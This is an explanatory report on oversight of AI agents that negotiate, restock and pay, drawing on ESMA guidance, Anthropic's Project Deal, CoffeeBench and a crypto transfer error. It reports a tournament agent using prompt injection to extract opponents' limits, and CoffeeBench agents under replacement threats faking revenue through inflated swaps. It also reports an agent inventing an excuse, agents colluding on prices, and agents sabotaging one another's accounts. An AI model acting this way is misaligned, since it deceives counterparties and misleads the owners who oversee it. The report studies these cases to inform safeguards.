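Financial regulators have gone further than most other regulators in deciding which limits a person may override. MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms, and technical standards known as RTS 6 require firms that trade by algorithm to block orders outside set limits on price, value and volume. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, explained how it interprets these rules in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026). The briefing followed a review prompted by "the 2022 flash crash in the Nordics". It does not name Citigroup, but this is almost certainly the same event, since the firm's orders traded in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden.

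ESMA treats hard blocks as mandatory and strongly recommends soft blocks. A limit that a trader or trading desk can override does not count as a hard block, and traders should not be able to get round a hard block by splitting a large order into smaller ones. Soft blocks should have lower thresholds than hard blocks and alert monitoring staff as well as the trader. ESMA also recommends that traders have to enter something to dismiss a soft block, such as the order's details again. Retyping 58 million into the same box would not have caught Citigroup's error, but having to type the value of the basket might have.

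By ESMA's definition, some of the firmest limits on AI agents are hard for the agent but soft for the user. Claude Code's automated check is designed never to approve actions it classes as "hard denies", such as sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants such an action can leave the mode that uses this check or run the command personally. The limit protects against a mistake by the agent, but not against a user who bypasses it in a hurry.

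The warning about split orders applies directly to AI agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents are designed to look for another path after a user denies a request. If a wholesaler caps each purchase at $5,000, an agent that needs $20,000 of cartons might place four orders. ESMA expects firms to apply limits to the original order as well as to its pieces, and to check the running total. However, the briefing's passage on this does not mention baskets. Citigroup had a limit on the order for each share but none on all 349 together.

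ESMA expects firms to test their blocks before use, after any major change to the algorithm behind them, and after any incident that suggests they are not working. Firms should also review the limits periodically and count how often each one is triggered. Citigroup had loosened one control in March 2020, when markets were volatile. The control suspended trading in a share whose price had moved by 5%. Citigroup raised that threshold to 15% and did not review it until after the incident.

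A firm that buys or outsources its trading software remains fully responsible for it. ESMA says the firm should help set the limits and be able to suspend or end the trading without the supplier's consent. Many businesses could not meet this standard with an AI agent that runs on another company's servers.

The briefing covers AI in less detail. Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 mentions AI specifically, so ESMA asks firms to cover their use of it in their annual self-assessment and to be able to explain how it affects their algorithms' decisions. It also says firms should allow for the risks of AI-generated trading signals when they design their blocks, and watch for small adjustments that add up to an untested change. The EU's AI Act does not currently class AI-based trading as high-risk. ESMA also says that a firm cannot escape the rules by having a person authorise each order, because trading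 still counts as algorithmic if software has set the price, timing or quantity.

The briefing is not binding, and firms do not have to explain why they depart from it, but MiFID II and RTS 6 do bind them. Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, a law firm's guide, suggests that British firms may also find the briefing useful, since they work under similar rules. None of these rules covers a wholesaler whose AI agent buys cartons, so the wholesaler decides whether that agent has a hard block.

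## Project Deal: agents that bargain without asking back

In December 2025, Anthropic ran an experiment in which AI agents spent a week buying and selling the belongings of 69 of its employees. Unlike the trader at Citigroup, who had two approval windows and a cancel button, the employees could not approve, change or stop anything once trading had begun. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

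### An interview in place of approval

The participants were volunteers from Anthropic's San Francisco office. Each had a budget of $100. After the trading, the company paid this out as a gift card, plus what the person had earned from sales and minus what they had spent. Before trading began, Anthropic's AI model Claude interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes. It asked what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Their answers became the agent's written instructions.

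The agents traded on Slack, the company's messaging system. Software gave them turns at random, and on its turn an agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. They bargained in ordinary language and never consulted their owners, even when several agents were bidding for the same thing. At the end, the owners met and handed over the goods.

Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In Runs A and D, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In Runs B and C, each person's agent had an even chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants exchanged goods only for the deals made in Run A. They did not learn which run was real, or how the runs differed, until they had filled in a survey.

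Employees could follow their agents in Runs A and B on Slack, but they did not know which model represented them and could not act on what they saw. The interview was their only means of control, which makes Project Deal an unusually clean test of control by mandate alone. Baum and colleagues recommend revising instructions after seeing early results, but nobody could do that here.

A short interview leaves a lot out, and one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. Another participant told Claude to spend up to $5 on a present for itself, and the agent chose 19 ping-pong balls for $3. A third agent, arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, apologised for a slow reply and blamed a house move that it had made up. The outing went ahead, and the invention did no harm. Making up the condition of a bicycle would be more serious for the agent's owner, and Anthropic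 cites such inventions as a risk of using a system like this in earnest without more safeguards.

### Better prices from the stronger model

Anthropic assigned the models at random in Runs B and C, so it could estimate what the stronger one was worth. The p-value in the table is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the models were equally good. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

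| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance of selling a listed item | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price of the same item when selling | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price of the same item when buying | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

Sellers with Opus earned an estimated $2.68 more per sale than sellers with Haiku, about 13% of the $20.05 average price across all four runs. A simpler comparison, of 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed run and Haiku sold in the other, gave a gap of $3.64. The first estimate is lower because it also accounts for the buyer's model.

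When an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both sides had Opus. Those averages cover different items, so they are probably weaker evidence about the models than the same-item estimates. Anthropic acknowledges that even the same-item estimates may overstate Opus's skill at haggling, because the agents chose whom to deal with and Opus may have been better at finding keen buyers.

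### The broken bicycle

One employee, Celine, was selling a folding bicycle that was about ten years old and needed repairs. Another, Rowan, wanted a bicycle and had asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck. In a market where every agent ran on Opus, Rowan's agent advertised for any bicycle and mentioned that it had up to $100 to spend. Celine's agent suggested about $75. Rowan's agent offered $55, Celine's agent proposed splitting the difference, and they settled on $65.

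When a Haiku agent represented Celine, the same bicycle sold to the same buyer for $38. The weaker model would have cost her $27 if that run had been the real one. This gap is extreme, about ten times the average.

If Celine had seen only the second sale, she would have had little reason to complain, because $38 is a believable price for a broken bicycle. A minimum price of $50 would have prevented that sale, provided the agent obeyed it. But to choose that minimum, she would have needed a fair idea of what the bicycle could fetch, the same knowledge she would have needed to recognise $38 as a poor price.

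Rowan's agent also made a mistake, though it had no measurable cost. By advertising its $100 budget, it told every seller that it was willing to spend the full amount on a bicycle. A person haggling would normally not reveal that.

### Losses the principal cannot see

In the survey, Anthropic showed participants their results from all four runs and asked them to rate the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents 4.06. Satisfaction was 0.217 points higher with Opus on a seven-point scale, but a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

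Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one of the mixed runs and Opus in the other, 17 ranked their Opus run higher and 11 ranked their Haiku run higher. If people had no preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time.

These results don't prove that participants couldn't see the disadvantage. The sample is small, and because the scale has unfairness at both ends, ratings can average 4 even if many deals were lopsided. Still, participants could compare both sets of results, while a business would have only one. They may also have cared more about what they got than about a few dollars. Someone who wanted a particular book might reasonably prefer the run in which the agent bought it, whatever the price.

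The sums were easy to miss. In the real market, the average participant sold 2.7 items and bought 2.7. At the estimated price gaps, using Haiku for that many deals would cost a participant about $7 on sales and $7 on purchases, or $14 over the week. Haiku users also completed two fewer deals each, but participants could not rate deals that never happened.

For a company, the same percentage could matter a great deal. If a wholesaler's AI agent paid 12% too much, roughly the disadvantage Haiku buyers had, for packaging that should cost $1 million a year, the overpayment would be $120,000. This figure is only an illustration, because second-hand goods sold in an office are a poor guide to the packaging trade. The limits that Knight and Citigroup lacked would not prevent such a loss, because it would be spread across thousands of orders of normal size, none of which would look wrong on its own.

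The wholesaler does have an advantage over Celine, because cartons are standard goods with a going rate. A manager who independently collects a few quotes each month could spot an agent that regularly overpays. If the agent collects all the quotes, the manager has nothing to compare them with.

### A number works better than a manner

Some participants asked their agents to be kind to colleagues, while others asked them to bargain aggressively. One told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic had Claude identify the aggressive group from the interviews, then compared their results with everyone else's.

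Aggressive sellers got roughly $6 more for the items they sold, but their asking prices were about $26 higher on average, which accounted for almost all of the difference. After Anthropic adjusted for asking price, the difference was about $1 and not statistically significant. Aggressive instructions did not significantly change the chance of a sale. Aggressive buyers paid an estimated 56 cents more than other buyers, a difference well within the range of chance.

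The agents had followed their instructions. Rowan's agent, for example, stayed in character as a cowboy throughout, wiping away tears and gazing at sunsets. This makes control by instruction misleading, because the principal can see from the transcript that the agent is talking tough, but not whether the tough talk has changed the price.

The asking price seemed to matter, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because participants chose their own prices and those who asked for more may simply have owned better things. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), which simulated consumer purchases between AI agents, provides better evidence. Buyer agents with lower budgets got significantly larger discounts on the same products. However, some buyer agents ignored the budget and bought things the user could not afford. A number in an agent's instructions can therefore influence the bargaining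 without being a strict limit.

The finding about manner is also provisional. A study of 69 people could have missed a modest effect, and Anthropic notes some tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that the way people prompt their agents affects performance.

### Colleagues with $100

Project Deal was a friendly market. The participants were volunteers who worked together at Anthropic, which makes AI models, and they probably trusted an AI agent more than most people would. 46% said they would pay for such a service. Anthropic did not design the market to be adversarial, and both sides of every deal used its models. The company warns that agents working for companies with stronger incentives might try to manipulate one another.

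The small stakes affect the two main findings differently. People selling a house would examine the price much more carefully than people selling a plush toy, so the failure to notice a bad deal may not carry over to large transactions, though it could well carry over to a business that makes many small ones. The price gap between models did not depend on how closely the owners paid attention, because they could not intervene.

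Anthropic says in a footnote that the lack of human involvement "doesn't reflect how we think agents should be deployed in the real world". It also says that policy and legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf do not yet exist. Courts have, however, already ruled on whether contracts made between trading programs are binding, as in Quoine v B2C2.

### Project Swap

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), published in September, describes a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away, had a short chat with Claude about their reading, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would like. Colliander's article for the Swedish business site Realtid, *AI ska förhandla din lön* (2026), reports 201 participants.

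Unlike Project Deal, the sequel measured how well each agent knew its participant's preferences. Each participant also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared this ranking with the agent's guess at it. The agent ordered 61% of the possible pairs of books the same way as the participant, where random guessing would get 50%. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for a five-minute conversation, and perhaps it is, but an agent that gets 39% of pairs wrong has a weak understanding of what the participant wants.

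The agents bargained well once trading began. Where the market fell short, it was mainly because the agents lacked information about their owners. A longer interview might help with that, but a stop control or an approval limit would not.

Anthropic also reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and with instructions it wrote itself, rather than the ones people had asked for. It told half of the agents to be ruthless and the other half to help everyone get a book they liked. According to Colliander, the ruthless agents did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Moving an agent from Haiku to Opus improved its result by roughly 0.12, about six times as much.

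This evidence supports the same conclusion more firmly than Project Deal's, because the people who wanted a hard bargainer could no longer differ from the rest in what they owned or asked for. It suggests that a company controls the result more by choosing its agent's model than by writing instructions about tone. In many companies, the manager who supervises the agent has no say in which model it runs on.

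### A tournament of negotiators

The largest study of bargaining between AI agents, *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025), seems at first to contradict this. In its competition, 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents then held 180,098 negotiations over a flat's rental contract, a job contract, or the price of a table or chair. Another AI model scored each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and firmness), and the researchers checked a sample of the scores by hand.

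Here the agents' manner did matter, and warm agents reached more deals and did better overall than cold ones. Dominant agents claimed more value when haggling over a price, but dominance gave no significant overall advantage in the contract negotiations, where the two sides could trade one term against another. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), many participants had assumed that a ruthless agent would win. One of them built an agent called "The Art of the Deal" to do whatever it took, but other agents routinely walked away from it, so it struggled to gain much.

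Differences in design could explain why the two sets of results seem to conflict. All the competition's agents ran on the same model, so their instructions were the main thing that could affect how well they did. The contestants had also tested and refined their instructions over several days, while Anthropic's employees made a remark or two in an interview. And with 180,000 negotiations, Vaccaro and colleagues could detect effects far too small to show up among Project Deal's 69 participants. Their study compares good instructions with bad ones, but not one model with another.

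It also shows how supervisors could misjudge agents. In the contract negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones. They came out ahead overall only because they reached agreement more often. Suppose a cold agent closes five deals in ten negotiations and saves $10 on each deal, while a warm one closes nine and saves $7 on each. The warm agent has saved $63 and the cold one $50, but a manager who sees only the average saving per completed deal would choose the cold one. Failed negotiations, like Haiku's missing deals, don't appear in the record of purchases.

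The competition tested one-time encounters between agents. Vaccaro and colleagues think that warmth might matter more, or work differently, when agents remember earlier meetings, as they could when a wholesaler buys from the same suppliers every month.

### Agents that give away their limits

The agent that claimed the most value in the competition used prompt injection. Its messages contained text that opposing agents mistook for legitimate instructions, and they responded by revealing the offers they were prepared to make. The agent then pressed for terms close to the best they had revealed. Its opponents rated the experience very poorly, which put it in the bottom 4% for satisfaction and kept it from winning the overall prize. The winner prepared methodically before each negotiation, and its instructions included safeguards against revealing its strategy to the other side.

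The person who devised the trick worked for a company that supplies AI negotiators to large corporations. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that such techniques may already influence commercial systems, and firms such as Walmart now use AI to negotiate with suppliers.

A leak of this kind lets the other side use a mandate against the person who gave it. Suppose the wholesaler authorises its agent to pay up to $1.20 for a carton that it could get for $1.00. If a supplier's agent learns the limit, it can hold out for $1.19, and the wholesaler would lose $19,000 on 100,000 cartons. Because the purchase is within the mandate, it triggers no alarm, and the manager sees that the agent followed its instructions.

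The wholesaler can reduce this risk by keeping the limit out of the agent's instructions. If the instructions give only a target of $1.00, and the ordering system separately blocks anything above $1.20, the agent cannot reveal the higher figure. But it may miss some deals worth making at $1.10 unless it can ask a person for permission to go higher.

Some manipulation doesn't depend on secrets. Microsoft Research's *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market with AI agents on both sides, found that leading models served people well under ideal conditions. As the market grew, their performance fell, and the agents became open to manipulation and biased towards speed. A purchasing manager would struggle to notice a bias towards speed, because the record would show a prompt purchase at an acceptable price.

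### When to ask back

Anthropic is now considering how often an AI agent should check with its principal during a negotiation. Colliander, relaying a *Financial Times* report based on unnamed sources, says the company has consulted law firms about how lawyers represent clients in negotiations. One idea is for the user to sign a document that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow, much like a power of attorney. The company is also considering how suspicious an agent should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". Anthropic declined to comment to the newspaper.

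In Project Deal, asking participants to approve each deal before it closed would have taken little of their time. Each of the 186 deals had two parties, so the average participant would have made between five and six decisions in a week. At two minutes each, that is about eleven minutes, hardly longer than the interview. The wholesaler's agent, with 600 offers an hour, can't ask about each one, but many people who use an agent for personal purchases will be closer to the Project Deal participants in how many decisions they face.

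An approval step would catch only the mistakes that the principal can recognise. The man with two snowboards would have refused the second at a glance. Celine would probably have approved the sale at $38, but she might have held out for more if the agent had also shown her a few prices for similar bicycles.

Operators can also check agents before any trading starts. In the United States, stockbrokers must seek the best available price for their clients, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. Anthropic's researchers suggest that AI agents may need similar certification, plus a test of whether an agent understands the person it represents. The book ranking is a simple version of such a test. A purchasing manager could do the same with ten sample offers, ranking them and comparing the order with the agent's. If the agent prefers the cheapest offer from a supplier that always delivers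 late, the manager can correct its instructions before it buys anything.

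## Walmart and simulated supply chains: agents that buy and restock

Large companies already let software negotiate for them over significant sums. Walmart, the shipping company Maersk and the telecoms company Vodafone use AI negotiators at scale, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), a trade-press article that mentions them briefly. The contracts are binding. There are too many for a human team to handle, so buyers have to exercise most of their control before the bargaining starts.

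The wholesaler could set up a negotiator of this sort for its cartons. The purchasing manager might allow a price between $1.00 and $1.20 and payment 30 to 60 days after delivery, and forbid any clause that ties the wholesaler to one supplier. The agent can trade one term for another within those limits, and anything outside them goes to a person. If the wholesaler borrows at 6% a year, paying for a $1.10 carton 30 days later saves it about half a cent, so the agent should accept a price up to half a cent higher for that delay.

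To choose those limits, an operator needs the same knowledge of the market that Celine needed to price her bicycle. If the range is too generous, the operator loses a little money on every contract.

### A thousand small contracts

Limits on each contract don't limit the combined effect of all the contracts. Suppose the wholesaler's software deals with 1,000 suppliers, each selling the wholesaler $50,000 of goods a year, and every supplier offers a small discount for payment after 30 days instead of 60. Each discount is worth having on its own. If the software accepts them all, the wholesaler will have about $4.1 million less cash at any given time, a reduction nobody decided on, even though the manager approved the limits for each contract.

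Citigroup's London desk had the same gap, with a limit on the order for each share but none on the whole basket. The wholesaler can use a similar remedy by keeping a running total of the cash its contracts tie up and blocking further changes once the total reaches a limit its finance director has set.

That works for things the wholesaler can add up, but some risks don't appear in the contracts. If half the suppliers buy their paper from the same mill, 500 contracts depend on that mill, and perhaps none of them mentions it.

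### Limits and targets

Many experiments give agents much broader instructions than a price range. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulated a coffee trade with two farmers, two roasters and two retailers. An AI agent ran each firm, starting with $7,000 and an instruction to maximise net income over 90 simulated days. The agents bought stock, set prices and paid invoices, and they could message or trade with any other firm. The researchers, from Sakana AI and the accounting firm KPMG AZSA, had eight models take turns running one roaster while Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the other five firms.

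Claude Sonnet 5.5 also did best as the tested roaster, earning an average of $15,925 over three runs, followed by GPT-6 Astra at $14,369. Sonnet paid about $4 a kilogram for unroasted coffee, while the other models paid $5 to $7. Sugiura and colleagues say its lead came largely from money that would otherwise have gone to the farms. They saw no misconduct in these runs.

They then gave each roaster a $20,000 revenue target in a set of 30-day runs. Each roaster's prompt included a threat of replacement for missing the target and the sentence "How you achieve the revenue target is fully your decision." GPT-6 Astra, running one roaster, proposed on the first day that the two firms sell each other 30 kilograms of roasted coffee at $1,000 a kilogram. When a second copy of GPT-6 Astra ran the rival, the pair made such a trade in all three runs. In one run, the price was about 60 times the market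 price, and each firm booked $30,000 of revenue from swapping similar goods.

Kimi K3.1 Pro accepted a trade of this kind in all three of its runs as the rival, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did in two of three. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never accepted, objecting in one reply that the swap had "no real economic substance". Whether the first roaster's accounts were honest therefore depended on which model its competitor had chosen, and the first roaster's owner would have no say in that choice.

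A price limit would have stopped these trades whatever the agents were trying to do. Consumers in the simulation would pay at most about $30 a kilogram, so a hard block at $60 would never have blocked a legitimate trade. The main advantage of fixed limits over an open-ended goal is that, as with the capital limit Knight lacked, nobody has to foresee what will go wrong.

However, a limit constrains only the quantity it measures. When the researchers replaced the revenue target with one for net income, two GPT-6 Astra agents each sold the other a kilogram of unroasted coffee for $12,000. Each booked a profit of nearly $12,000 and recorded the kilogram it had bought as stock worth $12,000. One of them then turned away orders from retailers to avoid roasting its $12,000 kilogram. An accounting rule that marked stock down to market prices at the end made such trades rare. The agents responded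 by holding back speciality coffee from retailers and selling it to each other at the highest price the rule allowed.

Adding one sentence to the prompt, either warning of an audit or banning fraud, also ended the trades at inflated prices. The agents then pursued the target by legitimate means, such as selling below cost. Operators should add such a sentence, but unlike a hard block, it works only if the agent obeys it. The experiment shows that such schemes can happen, but three runs for each pair of models are too few to estimate reliably how often.

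Supervisors might also check the wrong thing. In one of the 90-day runs, GPT-6 Astra issued more than half of its trading commands from a script it had written, which accepted offers above a minimum price and listed the remaining stock. A manager who reviewed the orders one by one would see the script's results but not the rule behind them.

Pressure has similar effects elsewhere. In one scenario in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026), GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct broke no rules in the control version but had a violation rate of 66.7% once the researchers added pressure. Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School tested 20 commercial models in a simulated vending business. Soltes told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that the misconduct they saw was "deliberately done by agents to maximize profitability". "Deliberately" may or may not be the right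 word for software, but an owner who watched only the profits would have had no reason to intervene.

### When the business is failing

An agent can come under financial pressure even if nobody writes a threat into its prompt. In *Claude Coke*, a position paper from ETH Zurich, Hollbeck, Peters, von Recum and colleagues (2026) studied what agents do when the business they run starts losing money. They covered 58 runs and about 53,000 decisions, or roughly 900 a run. A person who spent two minutes on each decision would need about 30 hours to check one run.

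The first of the experiments' three phases, set in a supply chain, measured how ordinary coordination failures between agents could cause a business to lose money. Bankruptcies were common. The second examined which tools the agents would use to recover the losses. Financial pressure could change which tools they chose and how often. The available options were often harmful, including dark-web activities. The third tested how readily agents using a web browser would complete an illicit purchase when the page gave little sign that it was illicit. Hollbeck and colleagues repeated the experiments in December 2026 with 16 newer models, two of which had been modified to remove their tendency to refuse.

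The researchers supplied the harmful options, so the results don't show that a failing purchasing agent would go looking for them. They do suggest restricting the agent's tools as a simple precaution, because an agent that can only order from approved suppliers has far fewer harmful options than one with an open web browser.

Problems can also arise from how several agents interact, which is more awkward for the operator because even a well-designed agent might end up acting desperately.

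### Orders that grow as they pass up a chain

Restocking shows how this can happen without any agent making a mistake. Suppose a shop buys coffee from the wholesaler, the wholesaler buys it from a roaster, and the roaster buys beans from farms. Each firm's agent keeps one week's sales in stock and assumes that next week will be like this one. Its rule is:

order = this week's sales + (this week's sales − last week's sales)

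The part in brackets adjusts the stock to the new level of sales. In week 1, customers go from buying 100 boxes a week to buying 110. The table gives the roaster's beans in boxes of finished coffee, and every order is assumed to arrive within the week.

| Week | Customers buy | Shop orders | Wholesaler orders | Roaster orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 120 | 140 | 180 |
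| 2 | 110 | 110 | 100 | 60 |
| 3 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 120 |
| 4 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |

Orders to the farms jump by 80% and then fall to a third of that peak, because customers bought 10% more coffee. Supply-chain managers call this the bullwhip effect. Each firm keeps one week of stock, so it doubles the initial jump in orders, from 10 boxes to 20, 40 and 80. If each firm kept two weeks of stock, it would triple the jump, and orders to the farms would reach 370 boxes.

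A manager at the roaster who questioned the order for 180 boxes would find that the wholesaler had really ordered 140, and would probably approve it. Giving the agents customer sales figures would help. If all three knew that customers were buying 110 boxes, each would add just ten boxes to its own stock, and the orders would be 120, 130 and 140. If only the wholesaler's agent knew this, it would order 130, but the roaster's agent would still order 160, so the wholesaler can't fix the problem alone.

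People who reorder once a week would take about a month to complete this cycle, but agents that reorder every hour could finish it in an afternoon, before anyone had read a weekly report. Real deliveries also take time, which tends to make the swings larger.

Prices can spiral in a similar way. In 2011, the pricing algorithms of two Amazon booksellers tracked each other and drove the price of an out-of-print biology text to $23,698,655.93 (Baronchelli, 2026, *Who governs the swarm?*). A maximum price would have prevented this, but restocking orders have no such obvious limit.

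### Agents that think alike

A simple rule is enough to make the coffee chain go wrong. Agents built on the same AI model can add another problem, because they tend to make the same choice at the same time. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that 18 of 30 agents starting work on a game independently gave their branch of the code the same name. That was harmless, but in another experiment the agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

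Every agent had a reason to ask more often, and their combined requests caused the flood. In a carton shortage, buyers' agents might likewise send repeated orders to any supplier with stock. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more than its own did, since they will have different information and won't all run on Claude. But many wholesalers could easily buy the same purchasing software, and their agents might then behave alike.

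Similar behaviour also makes it easier for sellers to keep prices up. Anthropic put three to eight agents with the same costs in a pricing game, where each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list. A worried operator would probably try cutting off communication first, but here it did not stop the collusion.

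Baronchelli describes similar results in earlier work. Simple learning algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating, and so did agents built on language models. In the language-model experiments, small changes in harmless-looking instructions affected how far prices rose. A company could therefore unintentionally raise prices by rewording a prompt, and not notice.

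In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), another simulated market, selling agents instead undercut one another until prices fell below the cost of a unit. The two simulations were set up differently, so their results don't contradict each other, but they make it hard to predict whether agents in a real market would collude or undercut one another. Sellers will readily block sales below cost to protect their own money, but they have much less reason to look for collusion that increases their margins.

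*Agent Bazaar* also studied a single agent that posed as many sellers, with differently worded but equally fraudulent listings. Comparing a purchasing agent's prices with a few other quotes is normally a good check on the agent, but it is of little use if those quotes all come from one seller under different names.

Conflicts can also arise inside one company. Anthropic gave three agents the same piece of software to rewrite, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents assumed that the others were obstructing them, and began disabling accounts and killing one another's programs. Newer models handled the conflict better, and 98% of runs with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Still, Anthropic concludes that agents do not automatically coordinate well because they are more intelligent or behave well individually. A company might create a milder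 version of this conflict by having one agent build up stock for purchasing while another cuts it for finance.

In the stock example, someone at the company has authority over both agents and can decide which instruction applies, but no one has that authority when the agents belong to competitors or to a buyer and its suppliers.

### Who could control the joint result

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), by the Australian research body Gradient Institute, warns that a group of safe agents is not necessarily safe. The four conditions help to explain why. The wholesaler and the roaster may each meet all four for their own agent, but neither meets any of them for the other's. The swing in orders can therefore continue even when each company has actual control of its own system.

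In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider what happens when such trading becomes common. They use "sandbox economy" to mean a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another, and "permeability" to mean how far trouble inside those markets can spread to everybody else. If present trends continue, they expect a large and highly permeable agent economy to emerge by accident. There may be no single party that can see the whole system, and agents will often make thousands of decisions too quickly for humans to oversee. They also foresee "high-frequency negotiation", in which agents bargain ever more often to get the best deal for their users.

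Tomašev and colleagues therefore want guardrails in place beforehand. One option is a separate currency for agents, which their owners could exchange for ordinary money only under regulated conditions. A crash among the agents would then take longer to reach people's bank accounts. The drawback for the wholesaler is that it needs real cartons and its suppliers want ordinary money. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a completely sealed agent economy would be useless. They add that how permeable the economy is depends on the choices of many people and firms, so no company can make the whole market less permeable by being careful itself.

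Checking every agent individually would not be enough either. Baronchelli and colleagues had groups of AI agents play a game that rewarded each agent for choosing the same name as its partner. A group could develop a strong preference for one name even when no agent showed that preference on its own. Baronchelli argues that thousands of bargains between agents similarly produce prices and standard terms that nobody authorised, even though people authorised each bargain.

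Baronchelli asks whether someone harmed by such an outcome can reach a person with the authority to correct it. Stock exchanges come closest to providing such a person, since they see the orders sent to them and can cancel clearly erroneous trades. A platform that hosted agents' purchases of cartons or coffee could do something similar. Baronchelli expects that a few platforms will govern their own agents tightly, but that nobody will be able to settle disputes between platforms.

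## Agents that pay: a mistaken $250,000 transfer and spending limits

Money that an AI agent sends by mistake may be impossible to recover, whereas a company can sometimes return goods that its agent should not have bought. On 22 February 2026, an AI trading agent called Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger its entire holding of a cryptocurrency token instead of a tip of about $320. By the agent's account, the tokens were worth about $250,000. Its builder, an OpenAI employee named Nik Pash, explained the error in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, which he wrote under the name pashpashpash.

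### What the agent had lost track of

Pash built the agent with OpenClaw, an open-source framework. He gave it an account on the social network X, access to trading software and a wallet holding $50,000 in the cryptocurrency Solana (SOL). Strangers then created a token named after the agent and put 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens, in its wallet. The agent repeatedly bought a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sent it to people who begged for money on X.

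On the morning of the transfer, Pash found that the agent had been stuck for more than six hours. Its conversation history contained a tool name that exceeded the AI model provider's 200-character limit, so the provider rejected every request. OpenClaw normally prompts an agent to save important facts to disk before condensing a long conversation, but the session crashed before that step, and Pash had to start a new one. The agent kept its notes and personality file but lost its record of the 52 million tokens, because that record existed only in the old conversation.

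Pash told the agent to read its earlier messages and carry on. From these it relearned its habit of giving tokens away, but not that it already held millions of them. A user then asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought roughly $320 worth of the token, checked its balance only afterwards, and assumed it had just bought all 52 million tokens it held. The purchase had added only about a tenth of 1% to the balance, as a check beforehand would have shown.

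Other explanations circulated. Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* reported that the agent sent 52,439,000 tokens instead of 52,439, which suggests a misplaced decimal point. It would be a remarkable coincidence, though, for such a slip to match the agent's whole balance. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) attributes the transfer to a misreading of the request, whereas on Pash's account the agent misread its own balance. The agent's explanation was also unreliable. It posted that it had tried to send $4, apparently confusing dollars with SOL.

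### What the recipient got

The agent valued the gift at $250,000, a figure ForkLog also reported, while Pash put it at $450,000 and SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* put it at $441,000. These estimates multiply the number of tokens by a market price. The recipient sold everything within about fifteen minutes and reportedly received only around $40,000, probably because there were too few buyers for so many tokens at once.

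The publicity increased trading in the token, which earned fees for the agent, and by the end of the day its wallet held more than $300,000. Some traders wondered whether the episode was a stunt. Public transaction records show the transfer and the sale, but the evidence for what caused the transfer is mainly Pash's own account.

Nobody could reverse the transfer after settlement, the point at which a payment becomes final. A bank can often return a card payment after a dispute, but a blockchain, the shared ledger that records crypto transfers, usually has no equivalent process. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, warns that people who pay in cryptocurrency can usually get their money back only if the recipient returns it. After selling the cryptocurrency, this recipient would have had only about $40,000 to return, even if willing.

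### The missing limit

Edge & Node, a crypto company, pointed out that nothing in the system checked the transfer before it went through. Pash had written that developers should shape an agent's personality and motives instead of telling it what not to do. A $1,000 limit per transfer, which the wallet enforced and the agent could not change, would have stopped this transfer and still allowed the usual gifts.

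A limit in dollars needs a reliable price, and Citigroup's order system showed what can happen when a price feed fails. A limit that blocks any transfer of more than 1% of the wallet's balance of a token would need no price. The intended tip was about a tenth of that limit, so the rule would have allowed it. The $50,000 Pash put in the wallet might also have capped his losses, but strangers had added assets worth far more.

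Pash met the first of the four conditions for effective oversight, knowledge of the system. He wrote that he knew to check a balance before and after a transaction and "still had an oversight that cost real money". He learned of the transfer when people began tagging him online. A stop control would not have helped by then, because the entire loss happened in one payment.

### How a payment mandate works

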